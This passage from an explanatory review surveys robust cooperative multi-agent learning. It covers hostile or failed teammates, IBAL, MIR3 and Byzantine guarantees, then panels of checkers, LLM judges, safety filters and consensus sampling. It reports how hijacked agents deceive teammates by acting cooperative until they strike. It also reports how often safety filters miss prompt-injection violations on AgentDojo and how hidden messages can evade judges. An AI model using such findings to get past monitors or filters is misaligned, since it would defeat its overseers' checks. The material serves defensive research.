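### Keeping a belief about who is faulty

Li and colleagues treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players use probability to reason about one another's private information. At the start of each episode, each agent is randomly made cooperative or hostile. An attacker controls the hostile agents, and the others are not told which ones those are. Each agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible combination of hostile members, and updates it as it watches the team.

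In the warehouse, the robot might start with a 10% chance that its partner is hostile. Suppose a working partner ignores a request for help 5% of the time and a hostile one 60% of the time. After one ignored request, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the partner is hostile at

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%.

After a second refusal, it is 94%. The robot should therefore keep waiting at the shelf after the first refusal, because 57% is below the 70% threshold, and switch to small boxes after the second.

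The solution they look for is an equilibrium, a set of policies that no agent can improve by changing its own. Given the history *H* that an agent has seen, its policy should maximise

Σ *p*(*θ* | *H*) × min over *σ* of *V*(*θ*, *π*, *σ*),

where the sum runs over the patterns *θ*, *p*(*θ* | *H*) is the agent's current belief in each one, and *V* is the expected return. The attacker always does its worst, but the agent weighs each pattern by how likely it now seems. Methods that don't update beliefs use the starting probabilities *p*(*θ*) instead.

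Li and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists when the numbers of agents, observations and actions are finite, though the agents may have to choose some actions at random. They also proved that agents that update their beliefs do at least as well in the long run as agents that don't. That proof relies on the beliefs eventually settling on the true pattern. An attacker can delay this by behaving like a working member until it strikes, as the hijacked payroll agent did.

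Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require each agent to know how its teammates make decisions. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the belief about who is hostile, which is possible because the designer knows the answer during training. The attacker also learns faster than the team, so the team always faces an opponent that has nearly adapted to the team's latest policy.

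The researchers tested the method on a simple game of matching choices, a food-gathering game with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four Marines against three. One agent was hostile in each attacked episode, and the researchers trained a new attacker against each finished team. Under attack, teams trained with the method scored close to the maximum still achievable in all three games, and about as well as teams told from the start who the attacker was. They clearly outscored teams trained with a version of the method without beliefs. When every member was working, they scored about as well as teams trained with MAPPO, the standard method that the new one extends.

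The attackers won partly by deception. In one battle, a hostile Marine advanced as if to help. Two damaged teammates, trained without beliefs, retreated to let it take over. This left a weaker Marine exposed, and the enemy quickly destroyed it. In a team trained with beliefs, a healthy Marine moved forward to shield two damaged ones, and the team still concentrated its fire.

These results cover small teams with a single attacker. Several attackers could support one another's disguises.

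### Training with broken cooperation

Agents can also prepare for failures without working out who caused them. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly cut the connections between members during training, so that each learns to manage with whatever cooperation is left. Their method, IBAL, works as follows:

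1. **Split the team.** At the start of each episode, the program picks a random group of no more than half the members. The rest form a second group. Sometimes the first group is empty, and the team trains without disruption.
2. **Measure influence.** The program estimates how strongly the second group's actions affect what the first group sees next, and how closely the two groups' actions go together.
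3. **Mask observations.** For each member of the first group, the program finds the parts of its observation that depend most on the second group, and sets them to zero. It hides the first group from the second in the same way.
4. **Disturb actions.** With a certain probability, the program replaces the first group's actions with those least connected to what the second group is doing. In the battles, this usually means retreating. The disturbances may become more frequent once the team is winning at least 80% of the time.
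5. **Train.** The team learns from these disrupted episodes with an ordinary method such as QMIX.

The measure in the second step is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities it is the same as total correlation. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the two groups' actions and *o*₁ what the first group sees next. Given the history so far, the second group's influence on the first is

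*I*(*o*₁, *a*₁; *a*₂) = *I*(*o*₁; *a*₂ | *a*₁) + *I*(*a*₁; *a*₂).

The masking reduces the first term on the right, and the disturbed actions reduce the second. (Some other methods penalise mutual information directly, but IBAL uses it only to choose the attack.) When the program separated one Marine from a team of eight, it masked 35 of the 80 numbers in that Marine's observation. These were mostly the numbers that described its seven teammates, although the program received no information about which numbers those were.

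Lee and colleagues compared IBAL with several earlier methods on six StarCraft battles, with teams of three to ten units. One of them, WALL (2025), trains against the "Wolfpack" attack, which hits one member and then the teammates that respond. The table gives average win rates (%) over the six battles and average training time over four of them.

| Training method | No attack | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One member disabled | Hours of training |
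|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 97 | 40 | 6 | 25 | 47 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 55 | 7 | 29 | 51 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 64 | 14 | 40 | 100 |
| WALL | 98 | 92 | 14 | 38 | 100 |
| IBAL | 99 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 56 |

WALL and IBAL each did best against the attack they had trained for. The column with a disabled member is a fairer comparison, because none of these methods trained specifically for a unit that stands still for the whole battle. There, IBAL won about twice as often as the next best method. Its agents had learned to reorganise. For example, when a medical unit retreated and stopped healing, damaged units went to it for treatment and then returned to the fight.

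The benefit depended on how many units the team could spare. With one of three Marines disabled, IBAL won 25% of battles and QMIX won none. With one unit disabled in a battle of nine against nine, IBAL won 99% of the time and QMIX 81%. With two disabled, IBAL won that battle 71% of the time and QMIX 35%, while in the battle with ten units IBAL won 58% of the time and QMIX 1%. No method could win the four smaller battles with two units disabled, so in those battles the task itself requires dependence.

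IBAL didn't lower ordinary performance in the six battles, but QMIX already won almost all of them. In harder battles with random units and starting positions, IBAL raised the win rate from 45–61% to 52–78% without an attack, and from 5–11% to 33–50% under the interaction-breaking attack. In a food-gathering game with ten agents, success without an attack fell from 97% to 96% with IBAL, which could easily be due to chance, while success under attack rose from 56% to 95%. By the rule *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*), that trade is worthwhile if such a disruption affects more than 2.5% of tasks.

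The clearer drawbacks are in training. IBAL took about 18% longer to train than QMIX, and designers have to tune how many members to separate and how much to hide, because too much disruption stops the team from learning. In one battle with five units, separating a single unit at a time worked best.

### The return a team can guarantee

IBAL's 86% win rate is against one particular attack, and a cleverer attacker might push it lower. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) studied the lowest return that any attacker could force and whether a team could learn that value from experience.

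In their model, which they call a Byzantine team decision problem, a central planner gives every member an action at each step. A fixed but unknown subset of members sees the whole plan and may overwrite its own actions before the team carries them out. The planner then sees the reward and the new situation, but not who changed what. The guaranteed return of a policy *π* is

*W*(*π*) = min over *q* of the expected return,

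where *q* is any way in which the hostile subset could overwrite its actions. The team's best guaranteed return, *v*\*, is the highest *W* that any policy can reach.

With a known set of hostile members and an exact model of the task, a designer can calculate *v*\* by working backwards from the last step:

*V*ₕ(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *u* of the expected value of *R* + *V*ₕ₊₁(*s*′).

Here *V*ₕ(*s*) is the best return the team can guarantee from step *h* onwards in situation *s*, *a* is the plan, *u* is what the hostile members do instead, *R* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the next situation. The planner assumes the most damaging overwrite for each plan and picks the plan with the highest return under that assumption. As with the robot that carried only small boxes, this caution can greatly reduce the return when nobody is hostile.

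The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose the planner sends a robot down one of two corridors, and a hijacked robot can block either one but not both. If the hijacked robot sees the plan first, it can always block the chosen corridor, so the guaranteed chance of delivery is zero. If it has to choose without seeing the plan, the planner can pick a corridor by coin toss and guarantee a 50% chance. Keeping plans secret from members that don't need them can therefore raise the guarantee, although those members then can't use the plans to coordinate.

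### Why good results can't certify the guarantee

Sun and Wang proved that a planner may be unable to learn from experience what a hijacked robot can reach, even when it knows which member is hostile. Their proof uses two cases that look identical to the planner. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose a delivery is worth 1 point, and the hijacked robot can block only the left corridor in case 1 and only the right corridor in case 2.

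| Planner's choice | Hijacked robot holds back, either case | Worst outcome in case 1 | Worst outcome in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the best guaranteed return is 1, because one corridor is always safe. If the hijacked robot doesn't interfere, every delivery succeeds by either route, and the planner learns nothing about which case it is in. If the planner always chooses left, its guaranteed return is 1 in case 2 but 0 in case 1. Whatever the planner does, its guaranteed return averages at least half a point per delivery below the best in at least one of the cases. After a thousand deliveries, all successful, the shortfall in that case totals at least 500 points.

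Sun and Wang split this shortfall into two parts. Let *m* be the expected return against the attacker's actual behaviour. Then

*v*\* − *W*(*π*) = (*v*\* − *m*) + (*m* − *W*(*π*)).

The first part is how far the team's expected results fall below the best guarantee, and the planner can learn to reduce it. The second part is how much the attacker is holding back, which the planner can't see. When the team takes the unsafe corridor and the robot stays out of the way, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

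They also designed a learning method that limits the first part. Over *K* episodes, the total of that part grows roughly in proportion to *H*²*S*√(*AK*), where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of situations and *A* the number of possible plans. Its average per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. If the attacker always does the most damage it can, the team's guarantee approaches the best possible.

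This result is theoretical and far from a practical training method. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of members, so ten members with five actions each have almost ten million plans. Each episode also requires solving a planning problem for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method. Even for two members with two actions each, in one situation and with one step, their formula gives no useful guarantee until after about five million episodes, though actual learning could be much faster.

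If the attacker may be holding back, the designer needs other evidence. One option is to take control of a member in a simulator and try the overwrites available to it. Any attack that works lowers the designer's estimate of the guaranteed return. Even when no attack works, the guarantee holds only if the tests covered every overwrite and the simulator matches the real task.

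## Training agents to rely less on one another

A designer can train team members to react less to one another in general, instead of preparing them for particular attacks. How much the team loses depends on what else it could do. Suppose the leading warehouse robot turns left or right at a junction equally often, the follower copies it, and the pair earns 1 point per junction. If always turning left also earned 1 point, the pair could give up copying without losing any points. If always turning left earned only 0.95 because the route is longer, the pair would lose 0.05 points per junction by reducing its dependence.

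Ordinary training gives the pair no reason to prefer the fixed route, even when it is just as good, but a penalty on dependence does. When the follower copies the leader, its turns carry 0.69 units of information about the leader's choice, the entropy of a fair coin toss. With a penalty of *λ* points per unit, copying scores 1 − 0.69*λ*, so the pair does better on the longer, fixed route once *λ* exceeds 0.05/0.69, or about 0.07. If both routes earn 1 point before the penalty, any penalty above zero is enough.

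### Penalising reactions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) presents a method called MIR3, which builds a penalty of this kind into training. The team maximises the expected total of

*r* − *λI*(*h*; *a*),

where *r* is the reward at each step, *h* is the members' history (everything they have seen and done so far), *a* is their actions, and *I* is mutual information, the measure that IBAL used to choose its attacks. The team trains under normal conditions, with no attacker. The exact *I* is too hard to compute, so a separate network estimates an upper bound on it from past episodes. The program subtracts the penalty from the reward, and an ordinary MARL algorithm learns from what is left.

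When a robot fails, its wrong movements change what the other agents see, and so become part of their histories. Agents whose actions depend less on their histories are less likely to follow the failed robot. The penalty also keeps each agent close to its usual mix of actions, such as advancing and shooting in StarCraft, unless departing from that mix brings enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

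The penalty also applies to a robot's reactions to walls and obstacles, because its history includes what it has seen of them. A robot that turns because it sees a wall is penalised as much as one that turns because its partner did. The total correlation that Karabag and colleagues penalised in the two-valley task measures only the dependence between team members.

The paper also includes a proof that the penalised reward is a lower bound on a combined measure of ordinary performance and performance under attack. But the proof assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all the ways of choosing hostile members. According to the paper, this assumption may be false and the bound may be loose, so the experiments are better evidence.

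### Marines and robots with a hostile teammate

The researchers tested MIR3 on six StarCraft battles, adding it to two standard algorithms, QMIX and MADDPG. They froze each trained team, then trained an attacker to do as much harm as possible by controlling one member. Teams trained with MIR3 withstood these attacks better than teams trained with methods that prepare them for hostile teammates, including M3DDPG and ERNIE. With no attacker, they performed about as well as unprotected teams.

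In a battle of four Marines against three, the unprotected MADDPG team moved forward without shooting and died. The MIR3 team ignored its hostile Marine and still concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time. The MADDPG teams protected by other methods were also harder to mislead, but they no longer concentrated their fire. With nine Marines against eight, even the MIR3 team's coordination sometimes broke down.

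The teams had extra units because, without them, one hostile member made the battles impossible to win. That was a reasonable way to compare defences, but the extra units are a form of redundancy, and MIR3's results depend on them. They also make the battles easier when no member is hostile, which could hide a small loss of skill.

In the second task, ten robots had to gather in one place. In simulation, unprotected robots learned to bunch tightly and wait for the rest, so when a hostile robot stayed away, they waited indefinitely. Robots trained with MIR3 chased the hostile robot, although they had never met one in training. The researchers then ran the trained policies on ten small real robots in an arena two metres square. There, the MIR3 team earned 14.29% more reward than the best alternative, while the unprotected team failed to gather.

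With the penalty, training took 3% longer in the robot task. In StarCraft, it took 11% longer with MADDPG and 17% longer with QMIX, but the timings varied too much for these two figures to be precise. In the robot task, the methods that train against attackers took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long as unprotected training.

### How large the penalty can be

The researchers tried values of *λ* from 0 to 0.1 in the four-against-three battle, using MADDPG. Increasing *λ* up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved its ordinary performance. Above that, ordinary performance and performance under attack both collapsed, because the agents could no longer use what they saw. In this battle, then, the team did not gradually give up ordinary performance for robustness.

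The researchers used 0.0005 for the StarCraft teams trained with MADDPG, which is right at the edge, 0.0001 for those trained with QMIX, and 0.00005 for the robots. A designer therefore has to find a suitable value for each new task, retraining the team to test each value. Trying five values takes about five times as much training as trying one, a far larger increase than the extra 3–17% per run.

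### Planning for a slightly worse world

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, also found that a little protection helps but too much hurts. They started from methods in which each agent scores its own possible actions, the scores combine into a team score, and each agent takes its highest-scoring action. Their version scores actions by the worst result in any environment within a distance *ρ*, the uncertainty radius, of the training environment. All the agents have to prepare for the same worst case, the one that is worst for the team, because their choices might not work well together if each prepared for its own.

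In one variant, the environment follows the training model with probability 1 − *ρ* and otherwise does its worst. If the worst situation is worth nothing, the value of an action becomes

*r* + *γ*(1 − *ρ*)*V*′,

where *V*′ is the expected value of the next situation and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary training uses the same formula without 1 − *ρ*, so this variant simply makes the agents more short-sighted. With *γ* = 0.997, they plan roughly 1/(1 − *γ*) ≈ 330 steps ahead. A radius of 0.01 shortens that to 77 steps, and a radius of 0.1 to about 10. Giving less weight to distant plans can help when the world may change, but an agent that looks only ten steps ahead can't carry out a long plan at all.

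Qu and colleagues tested this variant on a StarCraft battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, with noise in the enemy positions the agents saw. As *ρ* grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. They also trained agents to control a building's heating in Tucson and tested them in another season, first in Tucson and then in New York. The table shows average scores (higher is better) for a second variant that limits how far the probabilities of outcomes can shift. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are three ways of combining the agents' scores.

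| Method | New season: ordinary | New season: robust | New season and city: ordinary | New season and city: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| QMIX | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.478 | 0.520 |
| QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.861 | 0.654 | 0.733 |

In several cases, the robust teams also did better in the conditions they had trained in. Qu and colleagues suggest that errors already arise in ordinary cooperative training because each agent sees only part of the situation and acts separately, and that robust training reduces them.

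That is plausible, but the example they give for it is weak. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team's payoffs are:

| | Second agent chooses 1 | Second agent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| First agent chooses 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

VDN adds the agents' separate scores, and no pair of scores adds up to exactly these payoffs. In the worst case, every payoff is 0.4, which VDN can represent easily, but agents that plan for that case have no reason to prefer the pair of actions worth 1.0. VDN's closest sums for the original payoffs are each off by only 0.05 and still lead the agents to the best pair. The example explains why robust scores can be easier to represent, but not why the team would perform better.

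These experiments also changed the weather or the agents' sensors, but never made a teammate fail. A failing teammate changes what the others see too, but that change may fall outside any small radius.

### When caution breaks up cooperation

Caution loses the most points when team members can score well only by relying on one another. In the earlier warehouse example, a robot got 3 points for carrying small boxes alone. If it waited for help with a heavy shelf, it got 10 points when its partner helped and none otherwise. If the partner helps half the time, waiting averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the designer makes the robot cautious by subtracting half the standard deviation from each option's average. Waiting then scores only 2.5, so the robot carries boxes and gives up an average of 2 points per job.

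*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of game, known as a stag hunt. Under its approximation, penalising variable returns always means that a partner must be more reliable before cooperation looks worthwhile. For the warehouse robot, the required reliability rises from 30% to about 55%.

One proposal is to apply the caution to learning instead. The agent estimates the chance *p* that its partner will cooperate, and multiplies each learning update by 1/(1 + *βp*(1 − *p*)), where *β* sets how cautious it is. With *β* = 4 and an even chance of cooperation, updates are half their usual size, so a few random mistakes by the partner don't make the agent stop cooperating. Agents trained this way kept cooperating almost all the time with partners so noisy that other learners stopped, but the method had trouble when partners changed too drastically.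 Because it learns more slowly, the agent may also take longer to notice that its partner has really broken down.

Moderate caution about returns can still help agents cope with a noisy partner. In an Overcooked test from *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their undisturbed score when the partner's noise level was 0.3. Agents with more caution or none kept less than 40%. Moderate caution lowered scores only slightly when agents played with partners trained in the same way.

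A simpler method is to reward agents for acting more randomly, so that they meet more varied situations in training. This helped agents work with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, but *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found it wasn't enough in Overcooked or a game of tag.

### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

The broadest evidence comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which reports 82,620 experiments. These covered 18 tasks in simulations of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. For each task, the researchers trained teams with 34 set-ups, varying one setting at a time, and repeated each set-up five times. They then ran 27 tests on each of the 3,060 trained teams.

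Of the 27 tests, one had no disturbance. The other 26 measured how well the team performed during and after each of 13 disturbances. Six disturbances affected what agents observed and six affected their actions, ranging from random noise to attacks that a program had learned. Half of these 12 were small and hit every agent, and the rest were larger and hit only one. The thirteenth changed the environment, for example by making obstacles bigger.

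Robustness here means the total reward the team earns while the disturbance continues. Recovery, which the paper calls resilience, is the total reward it earns after the disturbance stops, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. A team can be good at one and bad at the other. In one task, noisy observations kept two drones from holding their exact positions, but they flew to their targets normally once the noise stopped. In another, two drones coped with extra obstacles, but when the recovery test started them unusually close to the target, they overshot it and struggled to settle. A pair of warehouse robots mainly needs recovery if one freezes for a minute and restarts, but it needs robustness if that robot never restarts.

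Under mild disturbances, the set-ups with the best ordinary performance also tended to be the most robust and to recover best. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage. A designer who expects only slight sensor noise may therefore need only good ordinary training, but such training is a poor way to prepare a team for a member that fails completely.

### Protection that doesn't carry over

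Li, Mao and colleagues also found that a team's performance under one kind of disturbance was a poor predictor of its performance under another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could still fail when their observations were wrong. The MADDPG algorithm did better with disturbed actions, probably because it adds noise to agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations.

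How well a team coped with small disturbances to every member was also a poor predictor of how well it coped with a large disturbance to one. This may help explain the weakness of M3DDPG, which prepares agents only for small changes. The paper describes these kinds of disturbance as uncorrelated, but its statistical tests show only that the correlations differ between groups, so some protection against one kind may carry over to the other.

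Controlling every agent with the same neural network, known as parameter sharing, often lowered all three scores. Sharing speeds up learning because the network trains on every agent's experience, but it makes specialised roles harder to learn and gives every agent the same weaknesses, as with copies of one language model. The effect depends on the task. Without sharing, MAPPO's ordinary reward was 38% lower in a StarCraft battle between identical Marines, but 41% higher when the agents controlled different joints of a simulated four-legged robot. Sharing also helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents had similar jobs.

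### Is lower dependence really free?

Many of these methods are tested on StarCraft battles, which are a weak test because agents can do well in some of them without seeing their teammates or enemies. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that knew only which unit they controlled and how much time had passed, so the agents had to learn a fixed sequence of moves. In several battles they did as well as agents with normal observations, and they failed to learn a good policy in only four of the benchmark's battles.

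A fixed sequence of actions carries no information about history at any given step, so MIR3's penalty on it should be zero. If such a sequence wins the battle, agents can stop reacting to one another without performing worse. MIR3's battles included extra friendly units, which probably made them even easier. Ellis and colleagues created a harder version of the benchmark with random units and starting positions, where a fixed sequence no longer works. Testing MIR3 on that version would better show how much performance it sacrifices.

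High scores can also hide how narrow a team's skills are. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that teams trained with QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle in a similar game against the opponent they had trained against, but their win rates collapsed when that opponent changed its strategy.

Easy battles can't explain every case, because IBAL raised ordinary win rates even in battles with random units and starting positions. But QMIX had lost many of those battles, so better training of any kind could have helped. Li, Mao and colleagues found that choosing the best settings for each task, without any method designed for protection, raised ordinary performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and recovery by 60%. Applying those settings to ERNIE, which is designed for protection, raised its scores on the same three measures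 by 89%, 66% and 83%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the settings by their scores on these measures.

Tuning can therefore hide how much protection lowers a team's score. If protection lowers the score by 5% and better settings raise it by 10%, a comparison with an untuned team makes protection appear to improve the score. The MIR3 tests reduced this risk by giving every method the same basic settings, though they may have suited some methods better than others. For the short-sighted variant from Qu and colleagues, the fairest comparison would be an ordinary team with a well-chosen discount factor, especially since Li, Mao and colleagues found that lower discount factors helped in tasks with short episodes.

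Even a fair test can miss a loss that matters. Suppose protection adds 20 points when a member fails, and the test finds no drop in ordinary performance but can't rule out a drop of 3 points. By the rule *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*), protection is worthwhile at any failure rate if there is no drop, but if the drop is 3 points, it is worthwhile only when a member fails in more than 3/23 of tasks, about 13%. If failures are rare, the designer needs enough test runs to tell a 3-point loss from no loss.

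## Using several models to check or filter the output

Training can't prepare a team for every failure, so some bad results will reach the end of the work. A designer can add checkers, which are models that examine each result before the team releases it. A checker can miss a bad result or flag a good one. With several checkers, the team also needs a rule for when they disagree, and that rule determines which of these mistakes the team makes more often.

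Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, independently of one another.

| The team blocks an output if | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Its only checker flags it | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | about 0.01% |

If three checkers each independently miss 20% of bad outputs and pass 95% of good ones, blocking on any flag lets through 0.8% of bad outputs (0.2³) and about 86% of good ones (0.95³). A majority rule lets through fewer bad outputs and blocks fewer good ones than a single checker does. Switching from a majority rule to blocking on any flag improves safety but reduces liveness.

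How much liveness is worth giving up depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose the payroll team prepares 1,000 payments and 10% of them are wrong. The majority rule lets about 10 wrong payments through and holds back 7 correct ones. If a single flag is enough to block a payment, about one wrong payment gets through, but the team holds back 128 correct ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if a wrong payment does at least 13 times as much harm as a delayed one. If only 1% of payments are wrong, that ratio rises to about 140, because there are fewer errors to catch and about as many correct payments to delay.

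A clerk would have to review 96 held-back payments under the majority rule, and 228 if a single flag is enough to block a payment. More than half of the 228 are correct, and a clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong may start approving payments without looking.

### How real checkers perform

The assumed error rates are optimistic for some jobs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports two tests of Llama Guard 3, a safety filter in commercial use. The filter missed 15% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of acceptable cases. On AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, it missed 46% of violations and blocked 10% of acceptable cases. A majority vote among three independent filters with the AgentDojo error rates would still miss 44% of violations. Blocking a case when any one filter flags it would cut the misses to 10%, but would also block 27% of acceptable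 cases.

Language models used as judges tend to approve too much. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The best voting rule, which blocked feedback when at least four judges objected, rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid.

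Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so at those rates the four-objection rule blocks nearly two valid items for every invalid one it catches. The judges are old models, and newer ones may be less prone to approving what they check. But the designer still needs examples marked by people to choose how many objections should block an item, and marking the output of five models took about 200 hours.

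Shared errors can cancel the benefit of a stricter rule. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models whether short factual claims were true. Half were true, and the other half contained a false number or name.

| What was false | Rule for accepting a claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Two of three judges accept | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| A number | All three accept | 20.1% | 27.3% |
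| A name | Two of three judges accept | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| A name | All three accept | 3.5% | 39.4% |

When the errors were false numbers, requiring unanimity halved the acceptance of both true and false claims. The team lost half its finished work, and the rest was no more reliable, since 58% of accepted claims were true with or without the unanimity requirement. When the errors were false names, requiring unanimity raised that share from 84% to 92%.

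Giving the same judges a trusted text to compare with each claim helped far more. They then accepted every true claim and no false ones. This is a best case, because each false claim was a small edit that the text directly contradicted. When a simple search program had to find the text for scientific claims, the judges accepted about 2% of false claims, down from 21.1%, but they also accepted only about 30% of true ones, down from 59.5%. References can also make judges worse. The judges accepted 13.8% of self-contradictory claims with a reference and 1.3% without.

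The model calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so nearly all the expense comes from obtaining the references. Zhou and Lin reduce this expense by fetching a reference only after the judges accept a claim. With false numbers, this halved the number of reference-based judgements and still let no false claim through. But it couldn't recover the 41.9% of true claims that the judges had rejected at first.

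### Larger panels and stronger judges

Shared errors limit panels of judges too. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes, roughly the same as the nine judges Kohli had tested. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with individually weaker ones that differed more from the rest raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that adding a second judge reduces bias the most and that judges beyond the third help little.

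Better ways of counting the votes don't solve the problem either. On a test where the real panel was right 72% of the time, Kohli estimated that nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they could use the correct answers. A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges trailed the best single judge on every set of tasks, by up to 14.7 points.

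Strong AI judges from different companies still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The panel of three was equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one point above the judges' average. On a second question set, which covered safety, the majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

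Hossain and colleagues recommend mixing strong and weak judges to get more independent evidence. Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy on the first set from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%. They also found that the best voting rule depends on whether most judges share a blind spot or only a few do. But on eight fact-checking datasets, their method for picking a rule selected a plain majority every time.

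Unanimous answers are least reliable on the hardest questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a panel of models agreed on 59% of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. When the researchers presented counter-evidence, the panel stopped agreeing on 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. A team could therefore challenge each unanimous answer and abstain if the panel stops agreeing, but most of the wrong answers would still get through.

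### Consensus sampling

All these methods need a judge that can recognise a bad output, but no judge can detect some faults, such as a message hidden too well in an image to be found by examining it. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) proposed a filter that uses the probability that each model would have produced the output, instead of examining the output for faults. The filter favours outputs that several models could have produced.

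The designer sets three numbers. There are *k* models, the designer is counting on at least *s* of them to be safe, and the method makes at most *R* tries:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Get the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Release the output with probability (average of the *s* smallest) / (average of all *k*).
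4. If the output isn't released, discard it and return to step 1. After *R* failed tries, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, the designer assumes two are safe, and the method tries up to five times. Outputs A and B are safe, and X is unsafe.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
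| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 60% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.363 | 67% |
| X | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.303 | 1.6% |

A team that used a random model's output would release X about 30% of the time. With consensus sampling, the chance of drawing X on a given try is the average of all three models' probabilities for X. Multiplying by the chance of releasing X once drawn cancels that average and leaves the average of the two smallest probabilities, 0.005. Each try therefore releases A 20% of the time, B 24.5% and X 0.5%, and releases nothing 55% of the time. Over five tries, the team releases A 42% of the time, B 52% and X 1.1%, and abstains 5% of the time (0.55⁵), when every try fails.

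The method's guarantee follows from the same cancellation. The average of the *s* smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any *s* models, including the *s* safest. So the chance of releasing something unsafe is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models in each try, and at most *R* times that over *R* tries. In the example, the two safest models produce X 1% and 0% of the time, an average of 0.5%, so the chance of releasing X in five tries is at most 2.5%. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which models are safe or has defined what counts as unsafe.

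Changing *R* shows what finished work costs in safety:

| Tries allowed (*R*) | Team abstains | Team releases X | Guaranteed limit on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 5% |

Kalai and colleagues proved that any method that abstains less often than theirs has a higher worst-case ratio of its own risk to the safe models' risk. But the limit applies to each request separately. If the chance of releasing X is 1.1% per request, a team that handles 100 similar requests independently has a 65% chance of releasing it at least once.

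### What the models must have in common

Consensus sampling requires access to every model's output probabilities, including those for text that another model wrote. A company that receives only finished text from its supplier can't use this method. Each try also requires generating a new output and calculating *k* probabilities.

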